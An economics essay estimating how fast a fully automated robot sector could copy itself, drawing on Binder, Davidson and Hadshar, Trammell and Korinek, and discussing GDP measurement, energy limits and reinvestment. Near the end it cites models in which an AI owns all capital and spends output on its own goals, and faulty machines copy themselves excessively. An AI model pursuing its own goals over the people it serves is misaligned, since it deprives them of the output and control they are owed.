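Patel's desert scenario holds everything outside the robot sector fixed, not just beaches, so Trammell's closest case is the permanent bottleneck. In both, machines multiply freely while most spending goes to things whose quantity doesn't grow.

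### What to track instead

Returning to fixed prices would not help much. Trammell writes that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, people near the beach would have free juice, but the economy would not have exploded in any useful sense. Yet at last year's supermarket price, the juice would be worth far more than everything else people produce.

The most direct evidence about a robot sector would come from separate counts. Inspectors could count the robots, power stations and tonnes of steel in the desert, and the meals, haircuts and hospital visits elsewhere. If the desert counts grew 101-fold and the others stayed the same, the two economies would have diverged, whatever happened to GDP. The counts would have to stay separate because a sum of different goods, such as 10 tonnes of coal plus 20 tonnes of sugar in the United Nations chapter's example, has no economic meaning.

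Energy use can be added up across industries, and Trammell suggests tracking it to see how fast civilisation is using up the resources of the universe. If the desert started with a thousandth of humanity's energy use, as in the earlier comparison with sunlight, total energy use would rise 10% in the first year and reach 11 times its original level by the end of the second. This is close to what Patel's alien would see. But a robot factory and an inefficient heater can use the same amount of energy, and energy figures would understate the growth of a sector that was becoming more energy-efficient.

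Trammell has also calculated a statistic that bears on whether a sector could run without people. He uses input-output tables to trace the money spent on a product back through all its suppliers, and works out what share ends up with the owners of machines and other capital rather than with workers. If capital's share were 100%, production could in principle continue even if everyone died. He told Epoch AI that capital's share had barely changed for American products, and that for semiconductors it had always been about half. If a robot sector were becoming self-sufficient, its capital share would rise towards 100%, perhaps while the sector was still too small to affect GDP.

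Welfare is a different matter, because a desert full of robots might do nothing for anybody. Trammell and Jones propose to measure it from what people will pay to stay alive. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.7 million, which means that people would pay about $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. People pay more for safety when they have more to live for, but also when they are rich enough not to miss the money. Interest rates help to separate the two, because they reveal how quickly an extra dollar is losing its value to people. The result is

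growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where i is the interest rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. From 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones estimate these at 6.0%, 4.7% for i and 1% for ρ, so welfare grew 2.3% a year and rose nearly sevenfold. The usual method, which converts consumption into welfare with a fixed formula, gives only about a doubling. The new measure includes the benefits of new goods and needs no price index.

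The welfare measure is also sensitive to the interest rate it uses. If the correct rate were four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, Trammell and Jones would find that welfare had fallen by more than half since 1940. A robot boom could make this problem much worse. If ordinary savers could invest in factories that multiplied a hundredfold each year, interest rates might reach thousands of percent, which would create bigger problems than an error of a few points. If savers could not invest in them, the rate in the formula would no longer reflect their choices. A simpler index like Jones and Klenow's would probably work better, because it would not rise for people who ate the same meals, worked the same hours and lived as long as before.

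### How fast life seems to change

Trammell concedes that real GDP growth might be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. GDP's path dependence is not an objection here, because the order of events also affects how dramatic a change feels.

This defence works fairly well for shoppers outside the desert. If they spend 1% of their money on robot goods and the rest at the same shops as before, growth of 4.7% describes their year better than growth of 10,000%. The defence works less well for people who care about the desert mainly for reasons other than buying from it, such as a general in a neighbouring country who is watching the drone factories.

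Real GDP can also grow through investment alone. Suppose the desert's owners kept building factories for one another until this construction made up half of GDP. If construction grew by 10,000% for another year and its share stayed at half, real GDP would rise about tenfold, but the shoppers would find the same goods in stores as the year before.

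## How fast machines could copy themselves

If the desert's robot economy grew 10,000% in a year, it would end the year with 101 robots for every one it had at the start. The number of robots grows far more slowly today. The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that pace, the number doubles every eight years.

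Parts of the market are growing faster. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 20% on 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). IFR (2026) reports that shipments of professional service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods around warehouses, rose 24% to almost 250,000. Humanoid robots are still rare. Epoch AI estimates that companies built about 16,000 in 2025, and in May of that year Forethought put the total ever built at under 100,000.

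People build, install and maintain these machines, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Patel mentioned 10,000% in passing and gave no calculation for it. Testing that figure requires working out how quickly a whole chain of mines, mills, power stations and factories could build a copy of itself.

### A steel mill and a machine shop

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

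Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. A machine in a steel mill produces two tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine shop turns one tonne of steel into one new machine a year. With 150 machines, the economy grows fastest with 50 in mills and 100 in shops. The mills then make 100 tonnes of steel, which the shops turn into 100 machines. If 15 old machines wear out during the year, the economy gains 85 machines, an increase of 57%. With 75 machines in each industry, the shops would build only 75, half the steel would go unused, and the increase would be 40%.

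Growth over the year is higher than 57%, because machines built in January can help build more in February. If every new machine starts work at once, the stock grows 76% in a year and doubles in about 15 months.

Speeding up only one industry has a limited effect. If the steel mills worked ten times as fast, nearly all the machines could move to the machine shops, but the growth rate would rise only from 57% to 85%. For the economy to grow 10,000% in a year, the rate would have to reach 461% (the natural logarithm of 101 is 4.61), and both industries would have to work about seven times as fast.

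### Binder's calculation for American industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the same method to American industry. He used the 2017 input-output tables and official statistics on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, how fast they wear out, and how many hours a week factories run. He then added the cost of robots and computing, the rising cost of minerals and energy, and construction delays.

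The table converts his results into growth over a full year, with doubling times in brackets. Each row also includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Plants staffed day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings, with free labour | 134% (10 months) | 297% (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 120% (11 months) | 253% (7 months) |
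| Costlier mining and energy | 101% (12 months) | 232% (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 80% (14 months) | 159% (9 months) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two columns. Robots could maintain machines faster than human crews, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. If factories ran only as many hours as they do now, growth would be 57% a year. All these figures are for an economy in which nobody consumes anything.

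For the last row, Binder assumes an average delay of one month before new equipment is useful and six months before new buildings are. Builders commit their materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

The assumptions about wear could be wrong in either direction. Official depreciation figures include obsolescence, but an economy that kept making the same machines would not have to replace any because they were obsolete. But a machine that runs all night probably wears out sooner, which could take 2.5 to 9 percentage points off the underlying rate. Neither correction would bring growth near 10,000%. Other rich countries' tables give results similar to the American ones, so the figure isn't peculiar to the United States.

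### Methods suited to robots

Binder considers these figures conservative because the production methods of 2017 suited human workers at human wages. He therefore repeated the calculation with other methods that companies already use or once used.

Some of the savings are simple. A company without staff doesn't need meals, offices, a payroll department or driver's cabs. Leaving these out raises growth to about 140% a year. Binder trusts this change most.

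Other savings depend on how industry would adapt to fast growth and cheap labour. In an economy that doubles every year, a cheaper, less durable machine would be a better buy than one that lasts 30 years, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the durable machine wore out. Robots and computing would also do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so factories could use more labour and less equipment. If AI also brought ordinary plants closer to the standard of the best ones, growth would reach about 260% a year.

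Some older production methods would allow even faster growth. American industry in 1947 used many more workers and much less equipment than today's industry does to make the same things. With free labour, its methods would have allowed a growth rate more than twice as high as today's methods do. An old steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is a good choice if the workers are cheap robots. Binder found 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades and calculated which of five different years had the best method for each. Combined with most of the other savings, using these methods gives growth of roughly 440% to 530% a year.

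Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, or growth of about 170% to 640% a year. The upper part of that range is speculative. For example, his limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get are estimates from the AI model Claude, not measurements. He doubts that existing or past methods could go much faster. Even at the top of his range, the economy would have to double more than twice as fast to match the desert's growth.

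### Payback times

Simpler estimates also tend to be around a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought, a research organisation, compare the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturers added in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings they used. (They write "billions", but the figures make sense only as trillions.) If factories made only more equipment and buildings, they would need about two years to double what they have. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, because robots could work at night and AI could run the factories better.

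Davidson and Hadshar's ratio leaves out wear and the mines and power stations that supply the factories. It also counts products such as breakfast cereal as if they were machine tools. Binder's tables account for all of this and still give about a year, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two estimates are not independent, because they use much of the same government data, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with bringing the approach to their attention.

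Another way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. Davidson and Hadshar assume a manual worker earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes a wage of $30 an hour and a mass-produced robot costing $30,000, which would pay for itself in six weeks. His price is optimistic for a full-size robot but not absurd. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size one.

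Six weeks is even shorter than the desert's 55 days, so growth of 10,000% a year would be quite plausible if robots could make more robots with nothing but their own labour. But in Binder's tables, an economy using the same $30,000 robot doubles about once a year, because robots are only a small part of what it has to copy. Even free labour would raise growth only from 120% to 134% a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth would fall to 58%.

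The payback calculation also values a robot's work at a human wage, but that value would fall as robots multiplied. Once every excavator and lathe had a robot to run it, the next robot would have nothing to operate. More robots would then be useful only with more machines, which take longer than robots to pay for themselves.

Davidson and Hadshar correct for part of this. A robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the sector would have to build whole factories within a year, and this part of the cost would be about ten times as high. Rushed construction also costs more. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI management shortens it to about a year.

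Besiroglu's estimate that the economy might double in about a year comes from a similar calculation for AI chips, which he described to Patel. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly as many operations per second as the human brain, by some estimates. It costs about $30,000, and if it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would then pay for itself in four to seven months.

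This estimate leaves out electricity, the data centre, the plants that make the chips, and physical work that chips can't do, such as mining copper. The result also changes quickly as chips get cheaper. The computing power that a dollar buys grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, doubling every 1.7 years. If that trend has continued, the payback time has roughly halved since Besiroglu gave his estimate in April 2025. But the economy still can't double twice as fast, because steelworks and power stations take as long to build as before.

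### From a yearly doubling to one every 55 days

Trammell and Korinek distinguish between machines that can copy themselves and machines that can also improve themselves. If machines only copied themselves, growth would be fast but steady, at perhaps one doubling a year. To reach one doubling every 55 days, the machines would have to become much quicker or cheaper to make.

Production usually gets cheaper as an industry produces more. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are two to ten doublings for energy technologies and farming, about three for the economy as a whole, and 0.2 for computer chips. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate.

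If r is the starting growth rate, R is the target and n is the number of doublings of the robot stock for each doubling of the growth rate, the transition takes

t = n(1/r − 1/R)

years. Here r and R are rates of the kind in the steel example, so a yearly doubling is 0.69 and growth of 10,000% a year is 4.61. The growth rate has to rise by a factor of 6.7, which takes 2.7 doublings of the rate.

| Robot-stock doublings per doubling of the growth rate | Doublings of the stock needed | Growth of the stock | Time, starting from one doubling a year | Time, starting from one every four months |
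|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7-fold | 1.2 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 8.2 | 300-fold | 3.7 years | 10 months |
| 5 | 13.7 | 13,000-fold | 6.1 years | 16 months |
| 10 | 27 | 170-million-fold | 12 years | 2.6 years |

The middle two columns show a sector that starts by doubling once a year. With Davidson and Hadshar's range, it would reach the desert's growth rate after one to six years. This makes 10,000% a year a more serious possibility than it seems from Binder's figures alone. But the same formula gives infinite growth within a year after that point, so the formula can't hold for long.

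It also assumes that everything the sector uses gets cheaper together. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a worse record of getting cheaper could hold back the rest. In the steel example, if the machine shops became infinitely fast while the mills stayed the same, the growth rate could not exceed about 190%, far below the 461% needed for the desert.

Old industries are particularly likely to lag because they already have much more experience. The number of humanoid robots could double 16 times before matching the human population, and their makers would probably learn a great deal along the way. But people have made steel and copper wire in enormous quantities for generations, so a new robot sector would have to produce more than those industries have ever made before it doubled the world's experience. The first ten doublings of a small desert economy might therefore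 make steel hardly any cheaper, unless AI found better methods through research.

Construction delays would be an even bigger obstacle. A sector that grows 10,000% in a year grows tenfold in six months. If everything it built took an average of six months to come into use, nine-tenths of its equipment and buildings would be unfinished or in transit. The working tenth would have to produce about 46 times its own value each year, whereas American manufacturing now produces about half the value of its capital. An average delay of one month would reduce the required output to about seven times the value of the working capital, which is still extremely high.

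Some delays would be hard to shorten. Making an advanced computer chip takes about 90 days from blank wafer to finished circuit. A robot sector that doubled every 55 days would roughly triple in that time, so chip plants would have to start three times as many chips each day as the sector needed that day. Concrete has to harden, and a new chip plant needs months of adjustment before it works well. To keep doubling that fast, the sector would probably need buildings that go up in a few weeks, or equipment that can do without buildings.

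### Flies, rats and octopuses

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to gauge how fast machines could eventually copy themselves. Some bacteria can double their numbers within hours, but anything that simple might not be able to rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days. Rats can double in about six weeks in good conditions. At that rate, a rat population would grow to about 400 times its size in a year, four times the growth in Patel's desert.

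Trammell prefers to compare robots to the octopus, an intelligent animal that can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, or double every 20 days. He considers this a low estimate for robots, because evolution probably didn't optimise octopuses to reproduce quickly. Each octopus egg also has to build an entire octopus by itself, whereas robots could divide the work among many specialised factories.

The animals are good evidence that no law of physics rules out such speeds for complicated things that move around and react to their surroundings, but they are much weaker evidence about factories. A rat gets its proteins, fats and energy ready-made from grain, so the six weeks cover only the last stage of production. For the rats to keep doubling, the grain supply would have to double every six weeks too, and Binder's method would count the fields as well as the rats. Octopuses also could multiply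 250,000-fold only if almost every hatchling found enough food, and Trammell accepts that they would need enough natural resources. In the sea, their numbers stay roughly steady because nearly all the young die.

Duckweed, a tiny floating plant that makes its own food, can double in a few days with light, water and dissolved minerals. But living things grow from common elements at ordinary temperatures, while a steelworks has to melt iron at more than 1,500°C in a heavy furnace. An industry that grew as fast as duckweed would need very different materials from the ones in Binder's tables.

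Smaller machines could also copy themselves faster. A cutting tool moving at a given speed crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. If every process sped up this way, shrinking a whole economy to a fifth of its size in each dimension would cut its doubling time from a year to about ten weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and the small machines would eventually have to make big ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect the fastest growth to come from nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Nobody has yet built a machine of this kind that can make a wide range of products, so the comparison with insects is a better guide to what might be possible in the long run than to the first robot factories.

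### Minerals, energy and land

Minerals would probably slow the first few doublings very little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would eventually need two to three times as much equipment for each tonne of metal, as the best ore ran out. Even if they needed 20 times as much, growth would fall only from 120% to 112% a year, because these mines are a small part of the economy.

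Later doublings would be harder. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would take about as much copper as all past mining has produced. Once that stock had grown tenfold, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take at least 100 times as much energy. A robot sector that grew far larger than today's world industry would have to switch most of its wiring to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

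Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and expanding the economy fourfold would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas production needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall to 26% a year. Coal could last far longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

Replacing fossil fuels would also slow growth. At the costs Binder expects for 2030, nuclear power would reduce growth from 120% to about 65% a year, and solar panels with four hours of battery storage to 57%. Four hours of storage isn't enough to keep factories running through the night, so the solar figure is optimistic unless the machines stop after dark. Neither figure includes construction delays. To double every 55 days, the sector would also have to double its power stations every 55 days, and these are among the most expensive things it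 would have to copy.

A desert would have plenty of room at first. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, and solar panels across all of it could supply roughly 20 times as much energy as humanity uses now. A robot sector that started with a thousandth of humanity's present energy use could double about 14 times before it needed all the energy from those panels. At a growth rate of 10,000% a year, this would take a little over two years.

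Fourteen doublings would be just enough for the first three rows of the learning table. But if learning depends on the whole world's experience, as it probably does for steel and copper, the useful doublings start only when the sector is as large as existing industry. The Sahara would then have room for about four useful doublings, so the sector might fill the desert before learning cut its doubling time to 55 days. Trammell makes a similar point about robots that fill the world before they invent the next, faster kind of robot.

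Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run a hundred trillion humanoid robots, if each used about 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a billion times as many as companies have ever built, which leaves room for 30 doublings. They conclude that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before energy ran out.

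This estimate counts only the power that robots use, but they would share the supply with smelters, mines and data centres. It also assumes about 100 watts per robot, while the robots in Binder's calculation draw about a kilowatt each. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity, so even at 100 watts each, a hundred trillion robots would need panels covering about half the planet's surface, more than all its land.

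Nuclear power would need much less land than solar power, but it would warm the planet more. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, while reactors add new heat. If reactors added heat equal to 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the planet would have to warm by about 5°C to radiate it into space, even if the warming didn't change clouds or ice. A sector that produced a tenth of that heat and grew 10,000% a year would produce the full amount six months later.

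## Who would buy the output of a robot economy

In the April 2025 interview, Patel also asked where the extra output would go, and who would consume it, if the economy grew 100 times bigger within a decade or so. The question is especially hard to answer for a robot economy in the desert, because robots don't buy restaurant meals or home improvement supplies.

There would always be enough income to buy the output, because whatever a sector earns from sales is income for somebody. A robot sector has no staff, so apart from taxes and rent, its income goes to its owners, who can spend it on themselves or on more machines.

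The economist Anton Korinek made a similar point when speaking to the podcaster Greenberg (2026) in *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* In the long run, he said, the economy produces what the people who earn the income want to buy. If multi-trillionaires earned most of it, production would shift towards their tastes. He takes the objection more seriously in the short run, because that shift would take time. If many people lost their wages first and cut their spending, the economy could fall into recession. This danger doesn't arise in Patel's desert, because nobody outside it loses a job.

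### Selling to households

Erdil thinks people would want a lot more of what they already buy, though perhaps not quite 100 times as much. Besiroglu points out that average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while some people have millions and still seem to enjoy having more. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

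At the desert's growth rate, the robot sector would soon meet this demand. Suppose it starts at a thousandth of the world's physical output. Growing 10,000% a year, it would reach ten times today's world output in two years and 100 times six months later, roughly enough for everyone to live like someone with $1 million a year. If it doubled once a year instead, it would take 13 years to reach ten times today's output.

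After that, the sector would need the new products that Besiroglu expects. At Patel's pace, households would have to find a use for twice as many robot-made goods every 55 days. Many products also take time to enjoy, and people have a fixed number of hours in the day.

The people with the most unmet needs also have the least money. A family living on $3,000 a year can't buy 30 times as much unless prices fall to a thirtieth of what they are now, or someone gives it money or a share of the robots. A sector could therefore run short of paying customers while many people still wanted its goods.

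People might also take some of the gains as leisure. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes speculated that his grandchildren's generation would work 15 hours a week. More leisure wouldn't slow the robot sector, which has no human workers, but it would reduce the output of ordinary industries. In the earlier example, robot goods keep 1% of spending and add 4.7% to real output in a year. If people also cut their working week from five days to four, and ordinary output fell in proportion, real GDP would end the year 16% lower. People are unlikely to cut their work that much in response to a 4.7% gain, so leisure probably matters more once robot goods make up much of what people want.

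### Robots that build robots

A robot sector could also grow for years while selling almost nothing to households. Its new robots would count in GDP as investment even if one company owned the whole sector and never sold a robot. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) counts what a company builds for its own use as investment.

Who buys a robot affects only which part of GDP it belongs to. BEA (2019) treats a car as investment if a business buys it and as consumption if a household does. A cooking robot would likewise be investment if a restaurant bought it and consumption if a household did.

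Either way, statisticians have to value the robots in dollars. If a robot only builds other robots, its value to an investor comes only from what it, or the robots that follow from it, will eventually do for somebody.

Suppose investors expect the desert's robots to spend two more years building robots and then start working for households, when each will be worth $10. At a growth rate of 10,000% a year, one robot today will become 10,201 robots by then, worth about $102,000 altogether. An investor who wants a 5% annual return would pay about $92,500 for that robot now. If an ordinary factory were still selling such robots for $30,000, buyers would quickly bid up the price.

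A year from now, the one robot will have become 101. Each will have only one year left to multiply, so it will be worth $962. Together, they will be worth only 5% more than the one robot is worth today.

The value of production follows the same pattern. At each year's prices, the sector would produce about $440,000 worth of robots in the first year and $460,000 worth in the second, so its dollar output would grow about as fast as a mature company's. Its share of GDP would hardly change, much as in the example where robot goods always take 1% of spending.

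If investors decided that each robot would eventually be worth 10 cents instead of $10, all these values would fall by 99%, including the sector's contribution to GDP today. A robot's eventual price depends on how easily robot-made goods can replace other things. The weak-links argument therefore still applies to a sector without household customers, because it affects what investors expect robots to be worth.

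Governments could be the final buyers instead of households. A government might buy robots that it could turn into weapons, and its purchases count in GDP too. Its demand might not level off the way a household's does, because the number of drones it thinks it needs depends on how many a rival has.

If the owners never sold any robots, statisticians would have no price to use. They usually use the cost of production instead, but a sector with no staff and no outside suppliers has few costs apart from wear on its machines and a return on the money invested in them. Both depend on the machines' value, so the calculation would be circular.

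### Gross and net output

GDP measures gross output, so it also counts replacements for worn-out machines. Suppose 1,000 robots each build one robot a year and then wear out. The sector's gross output is 1,000 robots a year, but its net output is zero because it still has only 1,000 robots. It could contribute to GDP this way indefinitely without growing or making anything for people.

Net domestic product excludes output that only replaces worn-out capital. According to ISWGNA (2024), an international working group on national accounts, the 2025 world standard makes growth in net domestic product the preferred measure in principle, though statisticians will continue to publish GDP. The new net measure also subtracts the depletion of natural resources, which would matter if the robot sector mined the desert it occupied.

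The difference between gross and net depends on how fast machines lose value compared with how fast the sector grows. If the stock of machines grows at rate g and loses value at rate d, the share of new machines that adds to the stock is g/(g + d). Both are compounding rates, like those in the steel example.

| Growth of the stock per year | Machines lose 5% of their value a year | Machines lose 50% | Machines lose 90% |
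|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 4% | 1% |
| 100% | 93% | 50% | 23% |
| 10,000% | 99% | 87% | 67% |

Ordinary wear would hardly matter in a fast-growing sector, because the machines wearing out would have been built when the sector was much smaller. Obsolescence could matter a lot more. If better models reduced the value of last year's robots by 90%, a sector that doubled every year would have net output of less than a quarter of its gross output.

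Robots can also lose value without wearing out or becoming obsolete. In the example with the investors, a robot's price falls 99% in a year even though newer robots are no better. Accountants treat this drop as a loss for the owner and don't subtract it from net output. The owners would be about $4,600 richer at the end of the first year, but both gross and net domestic product would include $440,000 worth of new robots.

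### How much the owners would reinvest

The reinvestment rate, the fraction of output used to build more productive capacity, largely determines how fast a robot economy grows. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, instead of roughly every year. The goods and services going to people would double at the same rate. In the desert, reinvesting half would cut growth from 10,000% a year to about 900%.

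Owners who consume less at first would eventually have more to consume. Suppose two groups of owners start with the same output. Output doubles every ten months for the first group, which reinvests everything, and every 20 months for the second, which reinvests half. After five years, the first group would produce 64 times its starting output and the second eight times. If the first group then began to consume half its output, it would consume eight times as much as the second.

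Reinvestment makes less difference early on. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the whole American economy after full automation, assuming no construction delays. Electricity and other utilities take 2.6 years to double if the economy invests half its output, 3.8 years if it invests 30%, and almost six years if it invests 20%. Investing more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

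Economists often model the choice between consuming now and consuming later with a formula,

growth rate = (G − ρ)/θ

where G is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how much owners discount the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is small, they reinvest about 1/θ of net output. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose most common answer for θ was 1, which would mean reinvesting nearly everything. The average was 1.35, or about three-quarters, while some other estimates are as high as 2, or half.

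The risk of losing everything would make people less patient. If owners thought they had a 50% chance of losing everything each year, ρ would be at least 0.69. In an economy that could double every year, G is also 0.69, so owners with a θ of 1 would consume all the net output and the economy wouldn't grow.

Competition might keep reinvestment high anyway, as Binder expects. In his example, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If this continued for ten years, the first would produce about 55 times as much. Besiroglu similarly told Patel that people who care more about the future save more, and so gain influence.

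The patient owners could be a small minority at first. If the owners of 1% of the machines reinvested everything and the rest reinvested half, the patient owners would have half the machines after 11 or 12 years at the growth rates in Binder's example, and after two years in the desert. Binder also calculates that if investors put a thousandth of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvested everything, total output would double in about 12 years.

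This argument seems stronger for governments than for companies. Military strength is relative, and Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A company that builds more factories than its customers need mostly drives down its own prices, and its shareholders may prefer a dividend. Governments can also tax the most patient owners or agree with rivals to slow down. Binder himself writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy, and that attractive new consumer goods would lower the savings rate.

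Owners who spend their earnings instead of reinvesting them would slow the sector's growth, but they might run out of things to buy. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a future in which a few people own the AI industry, already have nearly everything they want, and reinvest most of its earnings. With so few consumers, the machine economy would grow faster, at least until its owners saw no reason to build more.

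### An economy without human customers

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, asks whether an economy needs human customers. He begins, as Patel later did, with an alien looking at the Earth, who sees humans and machines interacting and can't tell which are in charge. Economists count the resources people use as consumption and those machines use as investment, but the alien would probably see two kinds of entity that both use resources and do work.

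In Korinek's model, humans and machines each supply labour and absorb some of the output, either to maintain and improve themselves or to multiply. The human share can be zero. He concludes that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible, and notes that machines wouldn't need to be conscious to absorb resources. This shows that machines alone could supply an economy's labour and absorb its output, but not that anyone would build such an economy or let it keep what it produced.

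Korinek also suggests that real growth would look faster if it were measured using the prices of what machines buy, such as chips, rather than what people buy. The things machines buy require less human labour, so their prices fall faster. The gap between the two growth rates could therefore be large.

Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that Korinek sees companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest current examples of artificial agents. He estimated that this part of the economy had grown by double digits over the previous decade, while the human part had almost stagnated. But these companies are a poor example of an economy without human customers, because they earn most of their money by showing advertisements to people.

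Korinek and Lockwood work out what people could get from an economy that mostly served machines. In their model, an AI owns all the capital, spends part of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on a tax on that capital. If doubling people's consumption is always worth the same to them, the best tax takes about 4% of the capital each year, however fast the capital grows. If people care less about each further doubling, faster growth justifies taking more now. For example, with θ at 2 and capital growing 20% a year before tax, the best rate is 11%. At the desert's growth rate, it is about 90%, and capital would still grow almost tenfold a year after the tax.

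Machines might also stop serving people without anyone choosing that. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either consumer goods or copies of itself. Some machines are faulty and copy themselves too much. If buyers can't reliably tell these machines from the others, market prices no longer direct resources to the uses that would benefit people most.

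National accounts have no category for consumption by a company, so if an AI firm used electricity for its own purposes, statisticians would normally treat the electricity as an input and leave it out of GDP. The new machines it built would still count as investment. But if the robot economy traded nothing with people, not even shares in its companies, no market would set a dollar price for its robots, and statisticians would have to guess how much to add to GDP.

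## What would happen to ordinary industries in the meantime

Even a robot economy with no human customers would need steel, machine tools and builders to get started, and at first only ordinary industries could provide them. Whether shops and restaurants carried on as before would depend on how much the new sector took from them and what it eventually supplied in return.

### Feeding the new sector

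The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple version of this early stage. Each year, the old economy invests a fixed fraction f of its output Y in an autonomous sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If K is the value of the sector's machines and buildings, and g is the rate at which it can copy itself,

dK/dt = gK + fY

If the sector starts from nothing and Y stays constant, then after t years

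K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes κ dollars of machines and buildings to produce a dollar of output a year, this happens when K = κY, or after

t = ln(1 + κg/f)/g

years. In the United States today, κ is about 3. The table uses a g of 0.6, near the lower end of Binder's range, which means one doubling every 14 months.

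| Share of GDP invested in the sector | Time until total output doubles | Total invested by then, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 0.58 |
| 2.4% | 7.2 years | 0.17 |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 0.012 |

Binder gives rounded figures of five years for the first row and twelve for the last. When investment is cut by a factor of 130, the time less than triples, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

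The second row is close to what technology companies already spend. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026, or about 2.4% of American GDP. Most of this money buys chips and data centres, which can't yet copy themselves.

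The calculation assumes that the old economy stays the same size. That can't be right for the first row, because 13% of GDP is everything Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing, including replacements. If 5% of the old economy's equipment wore out each year and nobody replaced it, about a fifth would be gone by the time total output had doubled. The assumption is much more realistic for the last row, where a robot sector overtakes everything else after receiving little more than 1% of one year's GDP.

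Patel's desert would need even less. A sector growing 10,000% a year has to produce far more from each dollar of equipment than today's economy does. If it reinvests all its net output, that output is g times K, so κ is 1/g and the formula becomes t = ln(1 + 1/f)/g. At that growth rate, g is 4.61. If a thousandth of GDP were invested each year, total output would double in 18 months at constant prices.

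### A model with 71 industries

Binder's fuller model starts with the present output and equipment of 71 American industries, rather than splitting the economy in two, and finds the fastest route to the mix of industries that grows fastest. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and power stations are expensive to build. Allowing for construction delays, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. The number of autonomous robots would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

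Binder requires households in this model to consume at least as much of everything as they do today. Without that rule, the modeled economy would stop producing many essential goods and services in order to grow faster. If consumption stays exactly at today's level, investment's share of output passes 60% in the second year and approaches 90% in the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would keep consumption flat for that long.

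A real economy would also have no planner to protect the shops. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would reopen because making things had become more profitable. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. A hardware shop owner would probably notice higher wholesale prices for ladders and power tools long before any robot-made goods arrived.

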